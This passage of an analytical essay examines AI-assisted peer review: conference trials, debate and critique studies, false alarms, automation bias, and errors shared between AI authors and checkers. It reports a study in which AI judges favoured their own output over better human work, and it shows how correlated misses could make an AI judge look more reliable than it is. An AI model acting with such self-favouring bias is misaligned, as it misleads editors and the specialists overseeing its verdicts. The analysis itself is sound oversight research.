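An AI system's detection rate doesn't show what happens when busy people use it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial, which took place at the ICLR 2025 conference. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews, and an AI system sent each reviewer private comments an hour after they submitted their review. The comments were requests to make vague criticisms specific, pointers to passages in the paper that already answered the reviewer's questions, and objections to rude remarks.

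Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. All the pairs came from reviewers who had taken up most of the advice. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for comments and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

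This shows that AI comments can make reviews clearer at about 50 cents each. It doesn't show that reviewers find more errors, because the AI system's designers told it not to add new criticisms. The system also rarely told reviewers they had misunderstood a paper, since it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage first.

The AAAI conference went further in its 2026 round by giving every paper a full AI review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). It could run code and search the web, and it critiqued its own draft before finishing. The reviews were labelled as AI-written, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

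Authors and committee members then gave 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. They rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

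Those two answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things, which is useful in a second reader. But they are opinions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Only 14% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Either the AI's objections rarely mattered, or reviewers had already made up their minds and didn't follow them up, in which case the AI could find a serious error without affecting the evaluation.

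NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* more closely resembles an auditor's situation. Some reviewers use a language model as they like and others get structured guidance, while area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. Adding a few papers with planted errors would let the organisers also measure how well reviewers detect errors.

### Whether assistance can replace expertise

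If AI help let outsiders judge frontier work, the shortage of specialists would matter much less. Experiments on debate give some reason to hope it could. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages in support. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. In an earlier study with human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

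The judges in these experiments lacked information rather than skill, and could understand the story once they saw the right passage. But an outsider who sees the right line of a proof in algebraic geometry may still not know whether it follows, and outsiders who took GPQA's specialist questions got only 34% right even with web access. One side of each debate also had a correct answer to defend, whereas in an audit both debaters may have missed the error.

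AI critique has produced more modest results, but the task is closer to auditing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also invented some. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms on this task. The model is now old and the work was ordinary programming, so the results don't settle whether an assisted outsider could match a specialist on a frontier paper.

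### False alarms and trivial complaints

Identifying false alarms can take a lot of expert time. When Bianchi and colleagues checked their program's reports on published papers, 17% were wrong. For most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, fewer than 10% of the reports on unaltered papers were clearly false.

Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Pooled across the leading systems, 30% of those to the astrophysics papers and 67% of those to the machine-learning papers were false. They also take the longest to check, because someone has to redo the derivation.

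True reports can waste time too. Skepthical made 106 reports on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Only three of the 106 were clearly false, and most of the others presumably described real but minor flaws. In MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra made about 15 reports per paper, and fewer than three per paper matched a known issue. The benchmark didn't penalise extra reports, so the rest are an unknown mix of false alarms and real issues that nobody had listed.

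If a specialist needs half an hour for each report, 15 reports on one paper take seven and a half hours. At that rate, the invented subfield's 100 papers a month would take 750 hours, but its 60 specialists have only 480. A validator like OSVerify's helps because sorting serious objections from minor ones may save a specialist more time than finding a few extra errors.

### Trusting the machine too much

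Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. A specialist may develop it after seeing an AI system be right many times. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

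| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience only partly protected people from wrong suggestions. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than AI help with no help, so some of the gap comes from right suggestions raising the figures in the middle column.

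Suppose auditors are as susceptible as the very experienced radiologists, and a specialist who sees an AI report finds 16% of the remaining errors instead of 29%. If the AI finds 70% of the errors and the specialist correctly confirms them all, the pair finds 1 − 0.30 × 0.84 = 75%. Without the bias it would find 79%. The pair would still beat an unaided specialist as long as the AI found more than about 15% of the errors. On this arithmetic, automation bias isn't a reason to refuse help from a good AI reviewer, but it does make the specialist miss more of the errors that the AI missed, which no one else would catch.

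A simple precaution is to have the specialist write down any doubts before opening the AI's report. This takes longer, so busy people will tend to skip it.

### Errors that the author and the checker share

The calculation above assumed that the specialist and the AI miss errors independently. An AI checker and an AI author are less likely to do so, since they may be the same model or have learned from much the same data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges agreed so often in their mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, *n* of them are worth

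*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. For nine to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44. A hundred such judges would then be worth only 2.3.

MathErrataBench also suggests that models tend to miss the same issues. All eleven models missed the same 72 of its 717 issues. If they had missed issues independently, the expected number missed by all eleven, found by multiplying their miss rates, would be less than one. Similar training is only part of the explanation, because some issues are harder than others for both people and models. But the 72 weren't impossible to find, since most of the benchmark's issues began as corrections authors made to their own papers.

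Liu describes a case in which a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times and found no problems, but OSVerify found another error, which broke the proof. Anyone who relied on the number of clean reviews would have been misled, because they all came from one company's models.

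Models with shared training can still catch some of each other's errors. OSVerify, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in the company's eleven preprints. Checking one passage at a time, and then one objection at a time, seems to reduce the correlation between the models' errors.

An AI tool used during review will also find fewer errors than its benchmark score suggests if authors have already checked their papers with a similar tool. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML let authors run their papers through Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gave feedback on about 4,500 of them, usually within half an hour. Authors who fix the errors it finds submit better papers, but the errors that remain are disproportionately ones the tool can't detect. The same happens when an AI research system checks its own drafts.

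AI judges may also be biased toward their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. The study tested models on tasks from Epoch's own research, not on refereeing. Still, a journal that let a model rank submissions might send its specialists polished AI papers while better human ones waited. Hiding who wrote a paper might not help if the model favors its own style of argument.

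### How fast an assisted read must be

Each month, the invented subfield receives 100 papers and has 480 specialist hours. To read every paper once, the specialists must cut the time per read from 20 hours to 4.8, or to 1.6 hours if each paper gets three readers.

A read of 4.8 hours is conceivable if the AI does the searching. With seven reports per paper at half an hour each, the specialist has 1.3 hours left to understand the main argument. With 15 reports, there isn't time to check them all. No trial described here measured how long specialists take with this kind of help, so the times in the next table are assumptions. It also assumes that specialists follow up every objection until no false alarms remain:

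| Type of read | Hours per read | Papers read | Detection rate | Flawed papers caught | Chance of a serious error after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 20 | 24 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 15.1% |
| Assisted, twice as fast | 10 | 48 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 15.1% |
| Assisted, fast enough for every paper | 4.8 | 100 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 15.1% |
| The same, if the AI's own drafts had no such check | 4.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 7.0% |
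| The same, if authors had already fixed what AI can find | 4.8 | 100 | 0.35 | 7.0 | 14.0% |

Saving time only lets the specialists cover more papers, whereas a better detection rate also makes each pass more trustworthy. The last two rows differ only in how much the AI can still find by the time the paper arrives, which changes the number of flawed papers caught by seven a month. Reducing the chance that a passed paper contains a serious error to 5% would require a detection rate of 79%.

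The specialists would also have less time for each paper as output grows. If it grew by 70% a year, as at ICLR, they would have 2.8 hours per paper after one year, one hour after three and 20 minutes after five. Nobody can audit a frontier result in 20 minutes, however good the list of possible errors is. At that point the subfield would have to let AI systems judge most papers alone and have the specialists check a sample of the verdicts.

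Suppose the AI judge has a detection rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, as OSVerify did on the First Proof problems. It passes 84 of the original 100 papers, and 10% of those have a serious error. The specialists read 24 of the passed papers a month, or 288 a year. If their detection rate is 29%, they find errors in about eight papers and correctly estimate that 10% of the passed papers are flawed, give or take three percentage points.

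That works only if the specialists are as good at finding the errors the AI missed as they are at finding errors in general. If they tend to miss the same errors as the AI, and so detect flaws in those papers at half their usual rate, they find about four flawed papers. They would then report that 5% of the passed papers were flawed, and the AI judge would look twice as reliable as it is.
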